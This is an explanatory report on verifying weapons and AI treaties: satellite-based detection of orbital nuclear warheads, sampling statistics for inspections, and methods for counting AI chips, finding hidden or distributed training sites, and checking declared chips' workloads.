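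Two physicists have worked out how an inspecting satellite could find a warhead. Both designs rely on detecting neutrons, uncharged particles that uranium and plutonium release when radiation strikes them. So far, both exist only as calculations and computer simulations.

### Protons in, neutrons out

A warhead's own radioactivity would be hard to pick out because space is full of radiation. In *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, Danagoulian (2025) proposes using that radiation as a probe. *Nature* published the study in July 2026.

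Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons in the inner Van Allen belt. Protons with enough energy for the method are most common between about 1,800 and 3,700 kilometres above the magnetic equator. Danagoulian models a suspect satellite at about 2,000 kilometres, in the same orbit as Kosmos 2553, carrying a thermonuclear weapon with a heavy uranium case. When a fast proton hits the uranium, it knocks neutrons loose, a process called spallation. A one-gigaelectronvolt (GeV) proton releases about 44 neutrons from a thick block of uranium. Over three orbits, or about six hours, the weapon would emit some 91 billion neutrons. The aluminium and hydrogen-rich materials that make up most of an ordinary satellite would emit hardly any.

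An inspecting satellite four kilometres below would carry a detector 30 centimetres square, small enough for a CubeSat, a miniature satellite built from standard 10-centimetre cubes. The detector has two layers of plastic that flash when a neutron hits them. Protons and electrons also cause flashes, so Danagoulian covers the detector with thin plates of diamond. These charged particles set off a signal in the diamond, but neutrons usually pass straight through, so the electronics discard any flash that coincides with a signal from the diamond.

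That leaves neutrons coming up from the atmosphere, where cosmic rays produce them. To exclude these, the detector counts only neutrons that hit both layers. The positions of the two hits, the time between them and the energy of the first hit show whether a neutron could have come from the suspect satellite.

The weapon's neutrons spread out in all directions, so very few reach the detector. The share that does is its area divided by the area of a sphere with a radius of four kilometres:

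0.3² / (4π × 4,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Over 7.2 days, about 1,200 neutrons would reach the detector. It would register only 0.54 per cent of them in both layers and from the right direction, and would lose 23 per cent of those while dealing with charged particles, leaving an expected count of about five. Neutrons arrive at random, so the actual count would vary. With an average of five, the chance of counting none is *e*⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent, so the chance of counting at least one is about 99 per cent.

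Danagoulian treats a single count as a detection. He estimates that stray neutrons from the atmosphere would cause a false alarm in fewer than 1.1 per cent of inspections. That rate may be acceptable for one suspicious satellite, but inspecting 1,000 innocent ones could produce up to 11 false alarms. Requiring two counts would lower the chance of detection to 96 per cent and reduce false alarms from stray neutrons to fewer than one in 10,000 inspections.

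### Shields, orbits and close approaches

These figures assume an unshielded weapon. Twenty centimetres of polyethylene would stop all but 3.4 per cent of the detectable neutrons, and the same detector would then have only a 16 per cent chance of counting one in a week. To restore the original odds, the inspecting satellite would need a detector about 1.6 by 1.7 metres. The shield would also trap heat and might make the weapon less reliable after years in orbit.

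Lead and tungsten also release neutrons when protons hit them, so a positive result would show that the satellite contained an unusual amount of heavy metal. That would probably, but not certainly, mean it carried a weapon.

The method also depends on the satellite's orbit. Most satellites fly well below the part of the belt where fast protons are most common, and a state that knew about the method could put its weapon at those lower altitudes too. In *Proton-Induced Nuclear Material Signatures for Space-Based Verification*, a second group, Murphy and Jovanovic, explore the same principle by simulating whether natural protons could reveal nuclear material inside simplified model satellites.

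Danagoulian chose the distance of four kilometres partly for political reasons, since Russian, American and Chinese satellites have passed within about 4 to 12 kilometres of one another or of commercial satellites without causing a serious crisis. At one kilometre the signal would be 16 times stronger, and ten detectors together would need only about an hour.

But staying close to a satellite for a week is different from passing it briefly. In Scientific American's *Detecting hidden nuclear weapons in space may be possible using cosmic rays*, the nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis says the idea could work in theory but warns that shadowing a satellite this closely could have political repercussions. In *A Tiny Spy Satellite Could Find A Hidden Nuke in Orbit* (Andrews and Scutero, 2026), the nuclear scientist Angela Di Fulvio doubts that a simple CubeSat has enough propulsion and control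 to hold its position, and the security expert Juliana Süß points out that Russia would see the inspecting satellite coming. Danagoulian himself says in Physics World's *Satellite-based sensor system designed to detect nuclear weapons in space* that nobody yet knows whether a reliable detector can be built.

### A warhead among 7,852 satellites

A state could also hide a warhead in one satellite of a large constellation. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) examines this problem using the American company SpaceX's Starlink constellation, which had 7,852 satellites in steady operation in March 2026. Chinese military analysts regard Starlink as a military system, and Huber argues that an inspection scheme that left out large commercial constellations would not satisfy China or Russia, though he does not accuse SpaceX of anything.

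Starlink satellites fly too low for Danagoulian's method, so Huber's inspecting satellite would produce its own radiation. A laser pulse would accelerate electrons to nearly 1 gigaelectronvolt, and a second pulse would collide with them. Some of the light would scatter off the electrons as a narrow beam of photons with energies of up to about 16 megaelectronvolts, enough to split uranium and plutonium nuclei. At 4.4 kilometres, the beam would be about as wide as the body of a Starlink satellite.

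The split nuclei release neutrons, but the beam also knocks some out of the satellite's ordinary metals. Slow neutrons point to a warhead, because the high explosive around its nuclear material slows many neutrons down, whereas an ordinary satellite emits almost no slow ones. At a distance of one kilometre, the beam's reflection returns after about 7 microseconds, while a typical fast neutron takes about 51 microseconds to arrive, so the detector can switch off during the reflection and start counting afterwards.

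Huber's basic inspecting satellite would join its target's orbit and stay within 1.8 kilometres. With less than six minutes of beam time, it would have a 90 per cent chance of recognising a warhead and would raise a false alarm in one inspection out of 1,000. The target would receive at most about 1 per cent of the radiation dose it gets naturally in five years.

Checking the whole constellation would produce about eight false alarms, each of which would lead to a closer inspection for gamma rays. This second test could distinguish a weapon from a harmless lump of heavy metal. A warhead emits gamma rays for about a millisecond after a pulse because fissions keep setting off further fissions. A 60-kilogram ball of depleted uranium cannot sustain such a chain and practically stops emitting gamma rays after 10 microseconds.

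In Huber's simulations, 69 of these satellites could inspect all 7,852 targets within five years. The median satellite would visit 141 targets. The satellites save fuel by using the Earth's bulge at the equator, which slowly turns the plane of each orbit at a rate that depends on the orbit's altitude. An inspecting satellite can change altitude slightly, wait until its orbital plane lines up with the target's, and then move in.

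Huber would need 17 inspecting satellites to inspect a random tenth of the constellation, or 785 satellites. That is a quarter of the 69 needed for the full survey, rather than a tenth, because the chosen targets are still scattered across many orbits. In the full survey, 11 of the 69 would be needed for just 67 targets in a few especially awkward orbits, and Huber suggests checking those targets some other way, perhaps on the ground before launch.

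Researchers have produced electron beams of about the right energy, though with less charge than Huber assumes. The main missing part is a powerful laser that can fire at least 1,000 times a second and survive in space.

### Why the target has to cooperate

A satellite could avoid Huber's inspection by changing its orbit. Even an innocent operator might do so, since some of Huber's designs involve approaching to within about 700 metres, close to the distance at which Starlink satellites seem to start dodging other objects. Firing a beam at another country's satellite without permission would also be provocative, however low the dose.

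Huber therefore assumes a new agreement in which the parties would set a yearly number of inspections and a way to choose the targets. A chosen satellite would have to hold its orbit until the inspection was over. The parties would also need to agree on radiation doses, safe approaches, reasons to abort and the rules for a second inspection. Huber expects the parties would want to examine the inspecting satellites on the ground, to make sure they worked and could do no harm.

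Inspections might require many days' notice, but this would not help a cheat much, because other countries could see if the owner moved the satellite.

The secrecy problem that worried officials in the 1960s may also have eased. Huber finds that 40 per cent of launch attempts in the year before the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature carried a reconnaissance satellite, compared with about 5 per cent today. Governments could open most payloads to inspectors before launch without exposing a reconnaissance satellite, although a state hiding a warhead would presumably put it in a payload it kept closed.

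### What a random tenth can catch

Suppose inspectors choose a share *f* of all satellites at random, and have a chance *d* of recognising a warhead in any satellite they inspect. They find a particular warhead only if they choose its satellite and the test works, which has a probability of *f* × *d*. The warhead escapes with probability 1 − *f* × *d*. If there are *n* warheads in different satellites, and each escapes or not independently of the others, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

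*P* = 1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ

For a random tenth of the constellation, *f* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.9. With five warheads, *P* is 1 − 0.91⁵, or 37.6 per cent, close to Huber's 37 per cent. The formula is an approximation, because inspectors would not visit the same satellite twice, but with thousands of satellites the difference is tiny.

Huber argues that a 37 per cent risk may be enough to deter a violation. Whether it is depends on what the state would gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught. If it weighs only these two outcomes, cheating pays only if

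*P* × penalty < (1 − *P*) × gain

If the chance of detection is 37 per cent, cheating loses on average only when the penalty exceeds 0.63 / 0.37, or about 1.7, times the gain. The table applies the same condition to other numbers of warheads.

| Warheads hidden | Chance of finding at least one | Penalty needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10.1 |
| 5 | 37.6% | 1.7 |
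| 10 | 61% | 0.64 |
| 20 | 85% | 0.18 |

Sampling therefore deters a large force much better than it deters a single bomb. That would have been adequate in the 1960s, when one bomb in orbit had little military value. Today, according to an estimate that Huber cites, one explosion would immediately reach about a fifth of low Earth orbit. A state that needed only one warhead would face a 9 per cent risk of being caught, so the penalty would have to be ten times the gain to deter it. If inspectors checked every satellite, the risk would be 90 per cent, and a penalty of one-ninth of the gain would be enough.

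The Outer Space Treaty sets no penalty, so the consequences of getting caught depend on how other governments react. Süß thinks the strongest deterrent for Russia at present is the prospect of angering China. Deterrence also depends on how likely a government thinks it is to be caught. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space-policy organisation, told Andrews and Scutero that publicising the ability to detect a warhead might itself discourage states from launching one.

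### Routes that leave the treaty alone

The experts who met in Geneva on 26 and 27 May 2026 looked for ways to check Article IV without reopening the Outer Space Treaty, which most of them considered politically unrealistic. Secure World Foundation's *New Report Examines How to Verify the Outer Space Treaty’s Ban* (2026) describes a mix of legal, technical and policy specialists. They discussed three approaches:

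- States could negotiate a separate verification protocol. Few participants thought this feasible in the current political climate.
- They could agree on how to interpret and apply the existing treaty.
- They could build up customary law through what they do, for example by declaring what their satellites carry and establishing norms for close inspections. GCSP calls this possibly the most promising approach.

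The participants gave the most support to sharing tracking data from governments and companies, perhaps through the United Nations. Only a few countries can track satellites well on their own. Shared data would let others check an accusation, but tracking cannot show what a satellite carries.

To find a warhead hidden on a satellite, the experts considered inspections before launch and several kinds of sensor in orbit. Some sensors would need the owner's help. X-ray imaging, for example, requires two inspecting satellites to stay in line with the suspect one. A single satellite that passively measures gamma rays could work without cooperation, but an uninvited approach might escalate a dispute. Announcing the inspection publicly or involving several countries could reduce that risk. Some participants doubted that a check run by the United States would convince its rivals, and suggested sharing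 the technology or the data with neutral countries.

Danagoulian's method is more feasible for now because it is passive and needs no new treaty. A group of states could try it on one suspicious satellite and publish the results, though a cheat could avoid it by choosing a different orbit. Huber's method would cover far more satellites, but it needs the kind of formal agreement that few people in Geneva expected.

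### From satellites to chips

Random sampling would work even better for AI chips than for satellites, because a large training run uses many chips at once. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random (0.3 per cent of the total), and have a 90 per cent chance of recognising forbidden work on any chip they check, their chance of detecting the run, *P*, is 1 − (1 − 0.003 × 0.9)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 93 per cent. Inspectors looking for a single warhead would have only a 90 per cent chance of finding it even if they checked every satellite.

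*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes sampling chips to look for saved copies of a model's weights or signs of tampering. It estimates that an agency about the size of the IAEA could monitor training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more this way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors arrive at short notice and ask to see specific chips by identifier. But random sampling covers only chips on a known list, so it would miss undeclared ones.

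A nuclear warhead must contain uranium or plutonium, and its owner cannot remove them without disarming it. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could use neutron measurements to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked similar. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that there is no comparable physical test for whether an AI system is dangerous.

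The closest equivalent for AI is the electric current a chip draws. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used it to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on one Nvidia H200 chip, but an operator can change the pattern by rearranging the work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead compares the current with recordings of the operator's declared work. This method fails if the operator secretly runs training during the recording. Across a whole data centre, other loads can look like training, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Even a perfect test for training would not show whether a particular run was forbidden.

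A disguise that works on one chip will probably work on the others, which breaks the formula's assumption that each violation escapes detection independently. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a disguise fools the test on every chip, inspectors cannot raise their chance of detection above 50 per cent, even if they check all 100,000 chips.

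## Finding undeclared AI chips

A verifier can check that a list of declared chips is complete by counting chips as they leave the factories and working out how many are missing from the list, or by searching for places where missing chips might be running. A good count makes the search easier because it limits how many chips could be missing.

### Counting from the factory

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to high-speed memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors would have to watch fewer than 20 factories.

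Inspectors would register each new chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. The parties would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. If simpler chips became good enough for a violation, a secret factory would be easier to build, but it would still be easier to find than the data centres that used its chips.

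Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for data centres, partly because most data centres have little to do with AI. When they wrote in 2024, other work used more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity. Baker and colleagues point out that tracking also works however widely a cheat spreads the chips. They would also compare buildings with their plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites, so that a declared data centre could not hide a room full of undeclared chips.

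New chips could also help to prove where they are. A server at a known location would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. Scher and Thiergart worry most that somebody could extract the secret key a chip uses to sign its replies and then answer from somewhere else.

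None of this accounts for the chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to specific companies and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

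A million chips is only 5 per cent of the total, but it would be enough for a thousand clusters of 1,000 H100s, each able to reach the draft treaty's limit in 23 days.

The count is also less precise than it looks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* attributes more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total, which suggests that the 20.2 million are H100-equivalents and not individual chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the estimates come mainly from industry analysts, company statements and financial disclosures. Governments could get a more precise count by demanding sales records.

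Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

### What a smaller site gives away

Of their three tasks, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. It is also the only one without a drastic fallback. If inspectors cannot tell what monitored chips are doing, they can switch the chips off, and if they cannot track new chips, governments can stop production, but neither step would stop the use of chips that nobody has found.

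Satellites are the best starting point because they can be used without the suspected state's permission. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW) and turn nearly all of it into heat. Removing that heat requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the building itself may cover only 2,000 square metres. So much cooling is unusual for a building that small. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

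Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest reliably detectable site has 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they acknowledge that this rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones.

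Drones and aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across, from the side as well as from above. But they capture only the outside of a building, and a government can close its airspace to them. Infrared cameras show how much heat a building gives off but not what produces it, so chips are hard to detect in a building that gives off no more heat than a supermarket. Baker and colleagues suggest combining infrared images with inspections of suspicious sites.

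Electricity records could reveal a data centre that looks like an ordinary building from above, if the utility cooperates. A data centre's consumption is high and barely changes between day and night. But even at 10 MW, it resembles the consumption of smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates for satellites and electricity records.

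| H100-equivalents | Approximate load | Cooling visible outside | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | One of 335 to 1,325 known data centres worldwide, or heavy industry |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel, supermarket or cold store |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Any of millions of medium-sized businesses |

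Intelligence agencies' other methods also work less well on small sites. The distinctive data traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Instruments that detect vibration, noise or radio emissions have to be close to the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching, although vibration can reveal underground machinery. Baker and colleagues would also examine the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised parts besides chips. A small site needs fewer parts and staff, so it leaves fewer traces.

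Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents can be found if nobody is trying to hide them. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal and would use a tenth of the million missing chips.

### Data centres under the sea

A government might try to hide a large data centre in the sea. Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial underwater data centres. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider whether a state could secretly carry out a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater.

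The site would need 150 to 200 MW, which would be feasible to supply because existing submarine cables carry several times that. Cooling would be easier than on land, because the sea absorbs the heat. In an early Microsoft test, cooling took only 3 per cent of the power.

Maintenance would be much harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. Not every interruption needs a technician, but people often have to unplug and reseat a connector or clean an optical fibre. In current designs, nobody can do that without raising the whole sealed capsule.

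Microsoft's servers failed at an eighth of the usual rate, perhaps because they were in dry nitrogen and nobody was there to knock them. But the servers contained no AI chips, and Teague and colleagues doubt that nitrogen would prevent faults in the optical connections. A state could install many spare parts and connections in advance, but only at high cost and with long delays.

Once the data centre was running, it would be hard to detect from its heat. As water flows through the site, its temperature rises by roughly

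Δ*T* = *P* / (*C* × *v* × *w* × *h*)

Teague and colleagues set *P*, the heat released per second, at 200 MW; *C*, the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, at 4 million joules; *v*, the speed of the current, at 0.17 metres a second; *w*, the width of the site, at 100 metres; and *h*, the depth of water that mixes with the warm flow, at 10 metres. This gives a rise of about 0.3°C. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by at least that much, and coastal currents are usually faster, which would make the rise smaller. But Teague and colleagues estimate that even 150 MW could warm the surface of a calm lake by 0.7 to 2.4°C.

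Sound is a slightly better clue. Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a listening device might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. The listening systems that the United States protected in the seabed negotiations would help little, because they rely on a layer of deep water that carries sound over long distances, and existing underwater data centres lie in shallow coastal water. To hear a data centre close to shore, a foreign state would probably have to put sensors within 12 miles of the coast, where the Seabed Treaty gives it no right to observe. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds, so identifying the source would probably require a sonar survey of the site.

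Construction would be easier to detect. The capsules are pressure vessels, like submarine hulls, and only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, mostly in large, well-known shipyards that satellites can watch. There are around 60 cable-laying ships in the world, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay heavy power cables. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that stops broadcasting. In 1969, American negotiators made a similar argument about nuclear installations on the seabed.

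The argument has a gap in both cases because a state could finish construction before the agreement began or pass it off as ordinary commercial work. An AI data centre would at least need repeated visits from repair ships. Teague and colleagues conclude that hiding chips in a mine or an ordinary industrial building would be easier.

### Splitting a run between small sites

A state or company might not need a large building, because it could spread training across several sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every small batch of data, which requires very fast connections. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then combine their changes over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that one such project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates once every 38 minutes.

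*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates training runs spread across sites that each stay within the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. It allows about two years for each run and assumes an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits a second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need two sites and $1.6 million of hardware. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 34 sites and $31 million, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

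The cost rises steeply because large networks are inefficient. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so combining them loses some of what each has learned. Small sites also have little memory, so the developer may have to train a smaller model than is ideal for that amount of computation. Rahman estimates that the model from the 10²⁶ FLOP run would be about as good as one from a well-planned run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data centre.

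These results are extrapolations. The largest published run of this kind that Rahman cites used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and he based his main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies. The two-site result is much more reliable than the one with 4,706 sites. It also fits the earlier estimate of four years for 16 H100s, since twice as many chips would take about two years.

Satellites are nearly useless for detecting distributed training, and Rahman expects internet monitoring to help little. Most traffic is encrypted, and each site would send less data than an average American household connection can carry. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that if the sites belong to different cloud companies, those companies might detect a training run spread across them from the addresses and volume of the traffic, but probably only by pooling their information.

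Rahman has more confidence in chip registers, because an inefficient network needs more chips in total. He also recommended the memory limit that the draft treaty now includes. The limit would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half, and a developer would need about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model. More sites mean more purchases and more people who might talk. An inspector who found one site might also find evidence there of the others.

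Researchers disagree about whether this is enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works and which published the draft treaty, is more optimistic. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* judges it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret from all the methods combined. Rahman himself is more cautious, rating chip registers and whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other private groups, but no method as highly effective against a state.

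### Looking for the load on the grid

Small sites still need electricity. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s in ordinary servers draw about 16 kilowatts (kW), and that cooling brings the total to about 26 kW. That is roughly as much as 20 average American households, which use 1.2 kW each. A home with that load would stand out immediately, so the chips would have to be hidden in a commercial or industrial building.

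About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average. Changes in power use over the day can help narrow these down. Most businesses use far more power when they are open, so their average load is only about half their peak. Chips used to train AI run around the clock, so their average load is close to their peak. Of 796 buildings with measured loads above 50 kW, only six had an average above 90 per cent of the peak in a typical month.

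If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have to check about 7,000. But the sample is not representative, and a national model of building energy use contains almost no buildings with such a flat load. A site could run only during business hours to look more ordinary, but it would then need about twice as many chips to do the same work.

Much of the equipment for this search already exists. About 85 per cent of American commercial meters record consumption every hour or every 15 minutes. Utilities also measure the power entering each feeder, a local line that serves many customers. A utility can subtract the customers' recorded use from that total to estimate how much power goes elsewhere. Parshall found that after such a subtraction on a university campus in California, a 26 kW load switching on would stand out at five to seven times the background noise.

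Utilities have found hidden loads of about this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that a typical site used 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, cut the theft by more than 80 per cent with smart meters, data analysis and about 9,000 measuring points across its network. In Dagestan, in southern Russia, engineers cut off the internet in two villages without warning and saw electricity demand fall by 3.2 MW, which they attributed to about 900 cryptocurrency-mining machines.

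These cases are encouraging, but nearly all of them involved stolen power or household accounts used for business, so the utilities had their own reasons to investigate. Comparing a feeder's supply with its customers' bills finds only power that nobody has paid for. If a company running a secret AI site paid for its electricity on a commercial meter, the utility would have no reason to investigate unless a regulator asked it to.

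More sensitive methods can produce too many false alarms. Chips training AI models draw power in regular pulses, and Parshall tested whether instruments could recognise these pulses from further up the power line. They sometimes could, but the United States has about 200,000 feeders, so one false alarm per feeder per day would add up to six million a month.

### Behind a larger customer's meter

Chips are harder to find if they share a meter with a larger business. Parshall assumes that a utility would notice a new load that made up more than a fifth of the total on the meter, so a 16-chip site would need a host using at least 128 kW. The United States has roughly 235,000 such buildings. Electricity records would narrow the search to those buildings, and inspectors would then have to choose among them at random.

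The table shows how many inspections a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site within two years. It uses the same kind of sampling calculation as the one described earlier for satellite inspections. The figures for 10²⁴ FLOP extend Parshall's method to the draft treaty's limit, and the other figures are Parshall's own, rounded.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Sites with 16 chips | Inspections a year if every visit to a site succeeds | Inspections a year if half do |
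|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 91,000 | 260,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,100 | 48,200 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,650 | 5,300 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 | 530 |

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A programme of that size could probably catch a run of 10²⁶ FLOP even if half the visits failed, because finding any one of the run's many sites could expose it. The same programme would be too small to enforce the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because inspectors would be looking for two sites among 235,000.

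Using fewer, larger sites might not help a cheat. A site with 2,048 chips would use 3.3 MW, and fewer than a thousand American businesses are large enough to hide that much power use. If inspectors knew the sites were that size, about 330 inspections a year would be enough, even for a run that needed only one site. If they did not know the size, they would have to search for small and large sites at once, which would raise the number of inspections to about 6,700 a year for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

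The number of sites a training run needs, and therefore the number of inspections, depends heavily on how efficient distributed training is. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on sites that obey the memory limit, Parshall calculates 298 sites and Rahman calculates 4,706. Parshall modified Rahman's simulator and assumed internet connections ten times as fast. If Rahman's figure is right, about 75 inspections a year would be enough. Better training methods would increase the number of inspections needed, because a run that uses fewer sites is harder to catch.

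Parshall's rule about hosts also makes inspection look easier than it would be. He tested a simple screen for lasting rises of at least 20 per cent in a customer's monthly consumption. It missed 17 to 26 per cent of the sites that the rule assumes a utility would notice. Allowing for those misses would nearly double the number of inspections needed for 16-chip sites. Repeat visits to a well-disguised site might also add little, because each could fail for the same reason.

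More efficient chips would make this approach harder. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by about 60 per cent a year. If the efficiency of a complete site improved at that rate, equipment as fast as 16 H100s would use no more power than an average household after six or seven years. An agreement that slowed chip development would delay this.

### Whose meters

Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own electricity. A large factory with its own power station might hide a data centre's electricity use from the grid operator, although the factory's fuel use, output and emissions could still look inconsistent. At a small site, a generator would keep any evidence out of the utility's records.

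He also assumes that the verifier can trust the meters. That is reasonable when a government is looking for a company's secret chips on its own territory, but much less so when the government itself is the suspect, because it could alter the records or keep its inspectors away from the site. If foreign governments used all 40 challenge inspections that the draft treaty allows over two years on possible hosts chosen at random, they would have only about a 2 per cent chance of finding any of the 131 sites involved in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

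Foreign inspectors would therefore need other evidence to decide where to look. A suspected government would find it harder to falsify chip records when the chips and the machines that make them come from other countries, as they often do. But China also has its own AI chips, including Huawei's, and inspectors who relied on foreign suppliers for their count would miss those unless they could enter the factories that make them.

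## Checking what declared chips are doing

A complete list of chips shows where a forbidden training run could take place, but not whether one is under way. At a declared site, the verifier has to confirm that the chips did the work their owner reported, and that they did nothing else in the same period.

Baker and colleagues group the methods for doing this into six "layers". They think that each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a regime that used several could survive the failure of one:

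- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the network that connects the chips
- analogue sensors, such as power meters, combined with reruns of the declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence activities

Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence need little new technology. The chip features, taps and sensors could reveal much more about a computation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade them until researchers make substantial progress.

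### Security features inside the chip

The most direct way to learn what a chip has computed is to have it keep a record. Many chips have secure boot, which is supposed to stop them from running system software that an approved party hasn't signed. System software controls everything else on the chip, so a verifier could require a version that logs every job. The chip would use a secret key to sign a certificate stating, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data, and the verifier would compare the certificates with the operator's declaration. Developers have already released a limited version of such certificates. The system software would also have to prevent the operator from deleting certificates or running jobs without them, since a missing certificate is harder to notice than a false one.

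A related feature, Confidential Computing, could protect the operator's secrets. Both sides would first examine a test program. The operator would then supply an encrypted model, and the verifier encrypted test questions. The chip would run only the agreed program and release only the result, which could be a single "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. The same method could help enforce a ban on dangerous capabilities, because the verifier could test a model without getting a copy of it.

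The main weakness is that the suspect owns the chip, and a company in the suspect's country may have designed it. A state that extracted the chip's secret key could sign any certificate it liked. Commercial chips have a discouraging security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security module made by Intel, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Software updates cannot fix every hardware flaw, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

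A simpler feature would count operations. H100s already have counters that do this, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as weak evidence if the operator is dishonest, because engineers designed them for debugging and the operator can access them through the chip's software. One alternative would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, using less than 1 per cent of its transistors. Each block would stop part of the chip from working once an authorised allowance of computation ran out. Nobody has built a working prototype. Chip companies might need 18 months to four years to develop this, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use.

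Separate devices could avoid some of the delay. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits next to an existing AI chip, saves snapshots of the chip's memory and controls which other chips it can exchange data with. An enclosure that detected tampering could destroy the chip. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

### Taps on the network

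The chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, and a tap on the cables between them could record a random sample. A trusted computer would then check whether the declared job would have produced that traffic. But the fastest links are often proprietary or packaged with the chips, so manufacturers would have to redesign them before anyone could tap every connection. Taps further from the chips are easier to install but miss much of the traffic. If the data is encrypted, the verifier also needs the keys.

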